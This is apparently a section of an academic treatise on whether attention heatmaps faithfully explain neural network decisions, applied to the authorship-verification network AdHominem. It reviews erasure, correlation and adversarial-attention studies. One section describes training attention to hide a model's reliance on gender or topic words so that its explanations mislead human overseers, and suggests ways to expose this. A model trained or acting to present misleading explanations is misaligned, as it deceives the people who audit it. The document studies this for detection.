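Attention weights have no sign, so they can only be correlated with the size of $\Delta_j$ and cannot show whether a word counted for or against a match. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) found a similar limitation in transformers that classify texts. It compared the ranking of words computed for one class with the ranking computed for another. The average Kendall's tau was below 0.05 for several attribution methods but near 1.0 for raw attention, which therefore ranked the words in almost the same order for either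 class.

*Rank-order erasure* removes several items one after another, starting with the one that should matter most. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) introduced a version that changes the weights but not the text. This version has five steps when adapted to AdHominem.

1. Encode both texts and record the decision.
2. Set the highest attention weight in one text to zero, and divide the other weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
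3. Recompute the distance from the same hidden states.
4. Continue down the ranking until the distance crosses 2.
5. Repeat the procedure with other rankings, including a random one, and compare how many erasures each needs.

If a ranking puts the most influential items first, erasing only a few items in that order should flip the decision. Without the division by the sum in step 2, the average would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training.

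The test should remove weights from only one text at a time. When no weights are left, Serrano and Smith replace the average with a vector of zeros. AdHominem's final layer turns a vector of zeros into the same feature vector for any text. If all weights were removed from both texts, their distance would therefore be 0, and the network would attribute them to the same author.

Decision flips also depend on how close a pair was to the decision threshold. A pair at a distance of 1.95 may flip after almost any erasure, while a pair at 0.5 may never flip. One remedy is to plot the distance after each erasure and compare the areas under the curves. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) evaluates attributions for language models this way, using the probability of the original output instead of a distance.

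The toy sentence "cuz it works" shows how much the partner text can affect these tests. To keep the arithmetic short, we also use the sentence vector, about (0.73, −0.08), as the feature vector. Partner text A has the feature vector (0.70, 0.10), and partner text B has (0.62, 0.57). The table shows the effect of setting each word's weight to zero.

| Word | Attention weight | How far the vector moves | Change in distance to A | Change in distance to B |
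|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuz | 0.816 | 0.94 | +0.640 | +0.005 |
| it | 0.123 | 0.12 | +0.104 | +0.098 |
| works | 0.061 | 0.07 | +0.050 | +0.044 |

Kendall's tau between the attention weights and the changes in distance is 1 for partner A and −0.33 for partner B, although the sentence and its weights are the same. Erasing "cuz" moves the feature vector much further than erasing any other word, but the vector lands on another side of partner B, at nearly the same distance from it as before. Testers should therefore record how far the vector moves as well as how much the distance changes. Attention weights might predict the movement well, since it depends on only one text, but still be a poor guide to the decision.

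### Attention compared with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace ran the first two tests in 2019 on networks that classify texts, answer questions or compare sentences. Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, as in AdHominem. For comparison, they also trained networks with a simple averaging encoder, which processes each word independently of its neighbours before attention forms the weighted average.

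The table gives their mean Kendall's tau between attention and each measure of influence. Where a cell has two values or a range, the mean differed between predicted classes.

| Data set | Task | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Hockey or baseball | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
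| Diabetes | Diagnoses in hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68 |
| CNN | Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 2 | Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A Kendall's tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 68% of word pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.08 means they agree on 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The network trained on 20 Newsgroups had an F1 score of 0.94, so poor training does not explain its low tau values.

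SNLI is the closest of these tasks to authorship verification because it involves two texts. But its network used the second sentence to set the attention weights in the first, which AdHominem does not do. Agreement between attention and gradients also varied a lot around the average. For one SNLI class the mean was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so attention followed the gradients fairly well in some sentences and hardly at all in others.

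Jain and Wallace acknowledge that words with no real influence may lower these correlations, because their order is mostly noise. If two rankings agree completely on the top 20% of words and order the rest at random, their Kendall's tau is about 0.36, almost exactly the mean reported for IMDB. So the IMDB result is compatible with excellent agreement on the words that stand out in a heatmap. The values for 20 Newsgroups are too low on average for this explanation to work.

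Their first reply is that noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet these two measures correlate much better with each other than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. This reply isn't fully convincing, because the two measures are similar. Gradients estimate the effect of changing a word slightly, and leave-one-out measures the effect of removing it, so they may agree even about words whose effects are tiny. SNLI, the one data set with pairs of sentences, is also an exception to this pattern, so the reply fails there.

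Their other reply is that, with leave-one-out, Kendall's tau was about 0.375 higher on average for the averaging encoder than for the LSTM. Noise alone can't easily explain this difference, because both encoders processed the same texts with the same irrelevant words. This suggests that the cause is the LSTM's hidden states, which mix information from different words. Jain and Wallace still leave open whether attention and influence agree about the top few words, and they admit that there is no objective threshold of correlation above which attention becomes a reliable explanation.

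### Erasing the highest weights first

Rank-order erasure avoids much of the problem with irrelevant words because it starts with the highest weights. Serrano and Smith applied it to the hierarchical attention network of Yang and colleagues, from which AdHominem takes its two tiers of attention. They trained the network to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic and to predict ratings from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. They tested only the last attention layer, which in these networks weights sentences, so they erased whole sentences.

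The first test compared erasing the sentence with the highest weight with erasing another sentence chosen at random. The table shows how often neither erasure changed the decision.

| Data set | Average sentences per text | Neither erasure changed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 87.7% |

Erasing the top sentence changed at most 12.9% of decisions about Amazon reviews, even though the average review had only about four sentences. If other sentences supported the same rating, the top one was still relevant, but it would be wrong to present it as the reason for the decision.

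In the vast majority of texts, however, erasing the sentence with the highest weight changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one. In most of the exceptions, the two sentences had similar weights. The size of the weights was less informative than their ranking. Even when the highest weight exceeded the random sentence's weight by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

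Serrano and Smith then erased items in rank order until the decision changed. They ranked the items by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of that gradient and the weight. They also tested flat networks, which have a single attention layer over all the words of a text, and varied the encoder.

Erasing in order of attention weight often flipped the decision with fewer erasures than a random order, but ranking by gradient frequently took fewer still. In ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking took fewer erasures than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, gradients did better than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight usually did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone.

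The appendix contains a result more favourable to attention. Serrano and Smith trained 24 networks, including some without an encoder. In 14 of them, erasing the item with the highest attention weight flipped more decisions than erasing the item ranked first by gradient. The advantage of gradients came from texts in which several items had to be erased before the decision changed. So a heatmap's darkest item may be a reasonable first guess at what the decision depended on, even if the darkest items together are a poor account of it.

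In flat networks with a recurrent encoder, the decision also often flipped only after a large share of a text's words had been erased, and most of those words had tiny weights. A list of hundreds of necessary words would hardly explain a decision. Flips took fewer erasures when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours, and far fewer when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. AdHominem has recurrent encoders on both tiers, so it resembles the networks in which attention did worst.

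All of these networks assigned a single text to one of five or ten classes. AdHominem compares two texts and has only two possible decisions, so the percentages do not apply to it.

### Disagreement between attribution methods

Low correlation with gradients is evidence against attention only if gradients are a good standard, and other attribution methods often give results that conflict with theirs. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention with five attribution methods on 500 texts or pairs per data set, using three training runs. Their recurrent network is more similar to AdHominem than Jain and Wallace's networks are, because it encodes the two texts of a pair separately and computes each text's attention weights without using the other text.

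Four of the five methods use gradients or closely related calculations. The fifth, LIME, works differently, which makes it a useful comparison for attention. The table shows the range of mean Kendall's tau for each method.

| Data set | Attention with the five attributions | LIME with the other four attributions |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb (single texts) | 0.20–0.25 | 0.56–0.65 |
| SST-2 (single sentences) | 0.11–0.14 | 0.44–0.50 |
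| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.20–0.25 | 0.23–0.33 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.22–0.32 | 0.16–0.27 |
| Quora (question pairs) | 0.01–0.10 | 0.17–0.21 |

On single texts, LIME agrees well with the other attributions and attention does not. Attention's low correlations there are evidence against it, because LIME has a different design and still agrees better. On SNLI, attention agrees with the attributions about as well as LIME does, so counting its correlations as evidence against it would mean counting LIME's against LIME too. Quora, where the network decides whether two questions mean the same thing, is perhaps the nearest task to authorship verification. Attention does worst there, but the attributions don't agree well with one another either.

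The problem is worse with transformers. With DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, most methods hardly correlated. Two methods that approximate the same quantity, SHAP values, had a Kendall's tau between 0.04 and 0.18. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation with attributions to judge attention. They add that similar heatmaps can have a correlation near zero. In one of their examples, almost all methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average Kendall's tau was 0.01.

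The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace this disagreement to choices such as the reference input against which a method measures a word's contribution. They argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. In AdHominem's second pair, leave-one-out would compare the ampersand with no conjunction, whereas Boenninghoff and colleagues compared it with "and". Both comparisons are legitimate, but a linguist interested in the writer's choice of "&" over "and" needs the substitution.

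The disagreement weakens the correlation tests much more than it weakens rank-order erasure. Serrano and Smith use gradients to choose which items to erase, not as a true measure of importance, and then count how many erasures it takes to flip the decision. If erasing three items chosen by gradients flips a decision, but erasing in order of attention weight takes eight, then a smaller set is sufficient to flip it, even if every other attribution method would have chosen different items.

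Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition, but asking people tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested three language models on sentence pairs and found no detectable correlation between an explanation's plausibility, measured by how well it matched human highlights, and its faithfulness, measured by an erasure test.

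### Unnatural inputs

Deleting words in an erasure test creates texts unlike any in the network's training data, so the output may change because the text is damaged rather than because the missing words mattered. To measure how much this affects the results for seven language models, Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of words that attention or gradients ranked highest, and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other texts. They then checked how much of the original prediction remained.

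In their worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty text. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, the score is 0.72, so these two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the prediction. If other words replace the removed ones, the score is 0.61 and the share falls to 39%.

Basu and Chakraborty repeated each test with 50 random sets of words of the same size. Their win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen words beat, so chance would produce 50%. For attention in Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, so the same weights looked faithful under deletion and worse than random under replacement. For attention in Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the win rates were almost equal, at 77.3% and 77.5%. They set the threshold for positive evidence at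 55%. In five of the 28 combinations of model and English data set, switching between deletion and replacement moved attention across that threshold.

The direction of the error also varied. On short texts, deletion usually made attention look better than replacement did. On long film reviews, deletion made attention look worse for most models, perhaps because removing 80% of a long text leaves little that resembles a review. AdHominem's reviews are of similar length, so a deletion test might underestimate how well its attention weights identify important words.

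Comparing against random sets partly answers this objection. Random sets damage the text about as much as the chosen set does, so damage alone should not produce a high win rate. But the Llama result shows that some of the problem remains, since both of its win rates already included that comparison. Basu and Chakraborty therefore recommend running both versions and trusting the result when the two agree.

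Another option is to train the network further on texts with masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that masking a word is a valid test only if the model saw masked texts during training. However, Basu and Chakraborty point out that after further training, the test applies to the adapted network and not to the one in use.

Serrano and Smith's method avoids damaged texts because the encoder always processes the original. However, a word whose weight has been erased can still affect the decision through the neighbouring hidden states, so the decision may still depend on that word even if erasing its weight leaves the decision unchanged.

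The newer experiments also suggest that gradients aren't always better than attention. In Basu and Chakraborty's English tests with deletion, 18 of 56 rankings had a win rate below 50%, 14 of them from gradients and 4 from attention. In some cases the gradients gave high scores to function words at the start of a sentence and not to the words that expressed an opinion. These findings show that the 2019 results don't apply to every architecture, but they don't overturn those results, which concerned recurrent networks and a different test.

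For authorship verification, substitution has an advantage over deletion and random replacement: changing "cuz" to "because" leaves a natural sentence. A fair test of AdHominem could therefore build on the ampersand example. Linguists would mark the non-standard forms in several hundred randomly chosen pairs of reviews without seeing the weights. In each review with at least two such forms, they would correct the one with the highest weight, restore it, and then correct the one with the lowest. Since both changes produce standard forms, unnatural text would be unlikely to explain any consistent difference between their effects. If correcting the highly weighted forms moved the distance by 0.20 on average and correcting the others moved it by 0.18, the heatmap would be almost useless for telling which non-standard forms had influenced the decision.

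## Testing whether other attention weights would give the same decision

Another group of tests keeps every word in place and redistributes the attention weights among them, whereas substitution changes the text and erasure removes words or weights. If most of AdHominem's attention in the microwave review were moved from "&" to "friends" and the distance between the two reviews stayed at 1.60, it would be hard to claim that the weight on "&" explains that distance.

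Jain and Wallace based much of their 2019 case against using attention weights as explanations on this reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year with four tests.

### Why alternative weights are easy to find

Jain and Wallace illustrate the argument with a film review that an LSTM network rated as negative, estimating a 0.01 probability that it was positive. The word "waste" stood out in the attention heatmap. They then found other attention weights that highlighted "was" and also gave 0.01. In their view, the two words can't both be responsible, so a heatmap that highlights only one of them is misleading.

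The argument depends on a premise called exclusivity: attention weights explain an output only if very different weights would have changed it.

In a classifier with two classes, some arithmetic shows why different weights often give the same output. The network multiplies the weighted average of the hidden states by a parameter vector $\theta$ and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the function $\sigma$:

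$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j h_j\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j z_j\Big), \qquad z_j = \theta \cdot h_j$$

Each hidden state contributes a single number, $z_j$, and the output depends only on the weighted average of these numbers. In an invented example, $z_j$ is −5 for "waste", −5 for "was" and −3 for "movie".

| Weights on "waste", "was", "movie" | Weighted average | Output | Divergence from the first row |
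|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −4.80 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | −4.80 | 0.008 | 0.31 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −5.00 | 0.007 | 0.53 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −4.33 | 0.013 | 0.12 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −3.00 | 0.047 | 0.53 |

The last column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Moving the weight from "waste" to "was" makes no difference because their hidden states have the same value. The values may be equal because the hidden state at "was" carries information about "waste" from elsewhere in the review. The network would then be responding to "waste" under either set of weights, and only the heatmap that highlights "was" would be misleading.

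### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace first tested random alternatives. For each text, they encoded the words once, then shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times, recomputing the output from the unchanged hidden states each time. They recorded the median change in the output. They measured change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. With two classes, it equals the change in the probability of either class. For the film review with "waste", the median change was 0.006.

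If all the weights in a text are nearly equal, shuffling them changes almost nothing, so a small effect proves little. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median change against the largest weight in each text. They found many texts in which one word had a large weight and shuffling still made little difference. They published plots rather than averages, so it's hard to say what share of the texts behaved this way.

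When Mohankumar and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of LSTM networks, the outputs again changed little, according to *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate.

The clearest exception was the task of finding diabetes diagnoses in hospital records. Shuffling the weights changed the output a lot when the network had predicted diabetes, but much less for records without diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are very reliable signs of the diagnosis. In the formula, those words would have high values and the rest low ones, so almost any shuffle would lower the average.

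AdHominem's short reviews with one strong habit, like the "&" in the microwave review, may resemble the positive diabetes cases. In a long review with many such habits, shuffling the attention weights would probably affect the decision less.

### Searching for adversarial attention

A random shuffle may miss the most damaging alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them directly. For each text they looked for $k$ sets of weights, $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$, that differ as much as possible from the original weights $\hat\alpha$ and from each other:

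$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha\big] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}\big]$$

None of these sets was allowed to change the output by more than 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. In practice, the researchers replaced this strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it, and afterwards counted only the sets that stayed within it. The score for a text is the largest divergence among those sets. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, which two sets of weights reach only if no word has weight in both.

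On many data sets, a large share of the texts scored close to this upper bound. Texts with one dominant weight were somewhat harder to manipulate, but the tendency was weak. Positive diabetes cases were again an exception and had low divergences, while negative cases had high ones.

When the network is confident, the tolerance allows large changes in the weighted average. At an output of 0.01, it permits any output from 0 to 0.02, and so any weighted average below about −3.9. In the three-word example, every row except the last would pass. Alternative weights can even make the network much more certain while staying within the tolerance. A tolerance on the weighted average would have been stricter, and it would have shown how many of the high divergences depend on confident outputs.

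### Whether the alternatives count as explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the finding that attention correlates poorly with gradients, but they have two objections to the argument from alternative weights.

One objection is that Jain and Wallace inserted weights from outside, although the attention module that normally produces them had been trained together with the rest of the network. They also ran a new search for every text. A film review of average length has 179 weights and the output is a single number, so it was hardly surprising that they found alternatives that gave the same decision. Nobody had shown that one network could produce all these alternative weights by itself. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention module might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

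This is a good reply to the claim that the heatmap with "was" explains the decision as well as the one with "waste", since no network had produced the "was" heatmap. But it doesn't show that the output depended on the weight of "waste". Setting weights by hand is a reasonable way to test for dependence, and Serrano and Smith's erasure test does the same. If "waste" can lose most of its weight without changing the output, the network didn't need that weight to reach 0.01, wherever the new weights came from.

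The other objection is that an explanation need not be exclusive. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". Suppose that "cuz" and "soooo" are each enough for AdHominem to recognise a writer. Moving the weight from one to the other would leave the decision unchanged, but a linguist who pointed to "cuz" would still have given a true reason. Jain and Wallace had considered this possibility and argued that the network should then highlight all the plausible explanations, though they conceded that others may be satisfied with a sufficient one.

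I think the objection to exclusivity is right about redundant texts, but it defends a heatmap only if the highlighted words were sufficient for the decision. The weights don't show whether they were, so someone still has to remove or replace words to find out. A court would also need to know that the heatmap shows one possible reason among several, because a defence lawyer could otherwise undermine it by producing another.

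### Training without learned attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the debate makes sense only for tasks in which attention helps. They trained each network again with uniform attention weights, so that it simply averaged its hidden states, and compared the F1 scores.

| Data set | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnoses | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Chronic or acute anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
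| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Single sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News, business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups, hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three data sets, learned attention made little or no difference. The gap on 20 Newsgroups amounts to roughly three of 334 test texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news data sets from their later tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of the most striking results against attention, that its correlation with gradients was lowest on 20 Newsgroups, is also weaker because the network hardly needed attention there.

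The IMDB result shows that a network can do almost as well without learned weights, but not that a network with learned weights ignores them. A network trained with uniform weights can adapt its other parameters to them, so the same network could do well if trained that way from the start but fail badly if uniform weights were inserted after training. To test whether a trained network ignores its learned weights, one has to replace them and leave everything else unchanged.

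### An adversary for the whole data set

To meet their own objection about weights from outside, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's outputs while attending to different words. For each text, the second network $a$ minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original network, TVD is total variation distance and KL is relative entropy. A larger $\lambda$ rewards differences in attention more heavily. Unlike the search for each text, this produces a real network that computes its own weights for any text.

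The table shows the most accurate adversaries with an average divergence of at least 0.4. For comparison, the fifth column gives the change in output for a network trained with $\lambda = 0$, which imitated the outputs without any pressure to attend differently.

| Data set | F1, original | F1, adversary | Change in output, adversary | Change in output, plain imitation | Divergence of the adversary's attention |
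|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.41 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.48 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.51 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.41 |

On all four data sets, a single network can attend quite differently from the original and be about as accurate. On three of them, its outputs are also nearly as close to the original's as those of a network trained only to imitate it.

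Differences between tasks appear when $\lambda$ rises. On IMDB, an adversary with a divergence of 0.62 still had an F1 score of 0.905. On the diabetes task, an adversary with a divergence of 0.65 scored 0.690, below the score for uniform weights. To perform well, the diabetes network had to attend to roughly the same words as it originally did, while the IMDB network could use many other attention patterns.

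Wiegreffe and Pinter say the results of the search for each text are considerably exaggerated, because their trained adversaries had to change the outputs more to reach the same divergence. But they confirm that adversarial attention exists for LSTM networks on some classification tasks, and say this should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". They also accept that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement if explaining a network means understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which compares attention with other attribution methods, likewise takes the trained adversary as a sign that attention is not always faithful.

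### Learned weights in a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence for attention comes from transferring the weights to another network. They replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word without its neighbours, and made the new network average the words using weights computed in advance. If the weights mark useful words, they should help even a network that doesn't use context.

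The table gives F1 scores for the simple network with four sources of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four data sets, the simple network performed better with attention weights from the LSTM network than with weights it learned itself. On IMDB, using the LSTM's weights, it did as well as the LSTM itself. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that attention weights are arbitrary.

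The adversary's weights performed much worse on three data sets. On SST and IMDB, they were worse than uniform weights, so they must have directed the simple network away from useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception, anemia, to its skewed classes and to a few highly predictive words that the adversary could not easily avoid.

In the diabetes comparison, the weights came from the adversary with a divergence of 0.65, whose own F1 score had already dropped to 0.690. Part of the fall from 0.753 to 0.503 may therefore reflect a worse network and not just different attention. SST and IMDB are better evidence because their adversaries were about as accurate as the originals.

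The weights could also help the simple network without marking any useful words. The LSTM network computes them from the whole text, so they can carry information about the answer. If it always highlighted a comma in favourable reviews and a full stop in unfavourable ones, the simple network could learn to infer the answer from the highlighted mark, even though neither comma nor full stop describes the film. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but a high score in this test does not rule it out.

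Even without such leakage, the test measures whether the weights mark words that are informative about the task, not whether the original LSTM relied on them. A similar transfer would be worthwhile for AdHominem because the claim of "linguistic importance" is partly a claim about the words themselves. A simple Siamese network could average single-word vectors using AdHominem's weights. If it verified authorship better with these weights than with uniform ones, that would support the linguistic claim even if AdHominem's own decisions depended on something else.

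### Attention trained to mislead

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) asked whether someone could hide a network's reliance on particular words. They added a penalty to the training objective for any attention on a chosen set of forbidden words.

Pruthi and colleagues trained LSTM networks to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. They made most of the surgeons in the data men and most of the other physicians women, so words such as "she" and "Mr" were useful. With ordinary training, these words got 50.3% of the attention and accuracy was 96.4%. When training penalized attention to them, their share fell to 0.08% but accuracy didn't change. A network that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalized network must still have been using them.

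The method worked less well on a sentiment task where the forbidden words made up almost half the text. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. BERT's stayed around 90%.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed heatmaps for the occupation task to three graduate students. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, and 0% when they saw manipulated attention. Their average trust in the manipulated highlights was 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 4, not far below the 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Highlights from an adversary of Wiegreffe and Pinter's type scored only 1.00, because most of them fell on a single uninformative word.

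These results show that whether a heatmap can be trusted depends on how the network was trained. Ordinary attention does not necessarily mislead. In the occupation task, the ordinary heatmaps gave the students a correct impression, because half of the attention went to gender words that the network did use. But in authorship verification, a vendor could penalise attention to topic nouns during training and sell a network whose heatmaps highlighted misspellings, while its decisions still depended on both texts being about microwaves. An expert witness would therefore need to see the training objective as well as the finished network.

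Replacing "microwave" in one of the two reviews and measuring the change in distance could expose the manipulation. Comparing runs with Kendall's tau would not, because every run would have used the same penalty and so would rank the topic nouns low.

### What later work settled

"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" agree more than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace's experiments support the claim that a heatmap doesn't show which weights were necessary for an output. The trained adversary also supports this claim, and it avoids the objection that the alternative weights came from outside the model. It doesn't follow that the highlighted words are irrelevant, and the transfer of attention weights to a simpler network is evidence against that broader claim.

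Later papers have not settled the debate. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes it as ongoing and concludes that the conflicting results leave attention without guarantees across tasks. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study, finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

Bibal and colleagues report that the answer seems to depend on the task. They cite a 2019 study by Vashishth and colleagues, which argued that attention over a single text acts as a gate that scales each word's contribution up or down, and that the weights do not explain the network's reasoning. AdHominem computes each text's weights separately, so in this respect it resembles the networks that classify single texts, where the evidence for attention as an explanation is weakest.

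The age of the experiments matters less for AdHominem than for newer systems, because most of the debate concerned LSTM classifiers with one attention layer, and AdHominem has two tiers of the same kind. However, the published figures do not apply to it directly, because its weights feed into a distance rather than a class probability.

### The missing control for AdHominem

Boenninghoff and colleagues do not report a version of AdHominem with uniform weights. The nearest comparison is with its predecessor HRSN, which had an error rate of 15.40%, compared with 14.70% for AdHominem. The difference is probably not due to chance, since the standard deviation over the five folds was below 0.2 points for both networks. But the networks differ in more than attention, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from attention.

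Even without the other differences, HRSN would be the wrong control because comparing against it can't show whether *learned* weights beat a plain average, which is what matters for the heatmaps. Boenninghoff and colleagues designed HRSN to keep only the last hidden state, so information from the first words has to be carried through the whole sentence. An average includes every position directly, so a plain average might beat the last hidden state without any attention. Yang and colleagues did compare learned weights with a plain average and found small gains, but on different tasks.

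A proper control would train four versions that differ in nothing but their weights.

| Version | Weights on words | Weights on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Published design | Learned | Learned |
| Word attention only | Learned | Uniform |
| Sentence attention only | Uniform | Learned |
| No attention | Uniform | Uniform |

The uniform weights should cover only real words and sentences, not padding. Each of the four versions would use the same five folds and test pairs, with several random seeds. Error rates for pairs of texts by different authors on the same topic would be worth reporting separately, because AdHominem's error rate is highest for those pairs and choosing the right words may help most there.

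If the version without attention also misclassified about 14.7% of pairs, learned attention would be unnecessary for the network's accuracy. If sentence attention accounted for the whole gain in accuracy, a heatmap of single words would have little support. Only a clear drop in accuracy when all words are weighted equally would show that picking out particular words improves verification.

Researchers could also run a test that takes less computation because it needs no retraining. They would shuffle the trained network's word weights within each sentence of one review 100 times, and record how much the distance changes and how often it crosses 2. For comparison, the "cuz" substitution, which corrected two words, changed the distance by only 0.02. A median change below 0.02 would mean that shuffling the weights typically has less effect than that minor correction.

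A search for adversarial weights would succeed too easily if it used only one text pair. In the toy sentence "cuz it works", suppose all the weight is taken off "cuz", with 0.67 given to "it" and 0.33 to "works". The new weights diverge from the originals by 0.44, but the distance to partner text B changes by only 0.005. The same change moves the distance to partner text A by 0.640, so someone who tested only the pair with B would wrongly conclude that the weights hardly matter.

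AdHominem gives a review the same weights whichever review it is compared with, so a fair alternative set of weights has to preserve the distances to many other reviews at once. This is much stricter than keeping one probability within 0.01, because the review's whole feature vector has to stay nearly the same. A trained adversary could meet this requirement by reproducing AdHominem's distances over thousands of pairs while moving its attention to other words. If such a network existed and made no more errors than the original, an expert could not present AdHominem's heatmap as the only possible explanation of a decision. If every attempt raised the error rate, as happened with the most divergent adversaries on the diabetes task, the heatmaps would have passed a test that most of the 2019 classifiers failed.

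## Why attention weights and influence come apart

An attention weight sets how much one vector counts in an average. In AdHominem, it doesn't necessarily measure a word's influence, because the LSTMs don't guarantee that the vector describes only that word, differs clearly from the other vectors in the text, or affects the output in proportion to its weight.

### A weight on a position is not a weight on a word

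Each hidden state mixes the word at its position with the words around it, so the weight of 0.816 at "cuz" in the toy sentence "cuz it works" applies only partly to that word. As a simplification, we can treat every hidden state as a fixed blend of the three words.

| Position | Attention weight | Share of "cuz" | Share of "it" | Share of "works" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuz | 0.816 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
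| it | 0.123 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| works | 0.061 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Sentence vector | | 46% | 31% | 23% |

The position of "works" gets 6% of the attention, but the word contributes 23% of the sentence vector, mostly through the hidden state at "cuz". A real LSTM does not blend words in fixed proportions, so we cannot read these shares directly from the network, and its attention heatmap misstates the words' influence in the same way by an unknown amount.

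AdHominem mixes information in two LSTMs. The second passes it between sentences, so the vector at the last sentence of a review can carry content from earlier ones. Multiplying word weights by sentence weights then attributes everything in that vector to the words of the last sentence.

Processing each word without its neighbours would solve the problem but reduce accuracy. Mohankumar and colleagues trained such a network and compared it with an ordinary LSTM. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 87.9% on Amazon reviews, from 92.3% to 85.4% on diabetes records, and from 99.1% to 42.0% on questions that require finding one fact in a short story. Authorship verification probably needs context too, since only the surrounding words show that a subject is missing.

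### When hidden states resemble each other

Neighbouring hidden states often point in similar directions because they share content. When they do, the weighted average hardly depends on the weights. The table shows this for two invented sets of hidden states. In both, most of the weight moves from "cuz" to "works".

| | Similar hidden states | Diverse hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| cuz | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.0, 0.2) |
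| it | (1.0, 0.4) | (−0.3, 0.9) |
| works | (0.9, 0.5) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Average with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | (0.99, 0.25) | (0.71, 0.17) |
| Average with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | (0.92, 0.46) | (−0.41, −0.53) |
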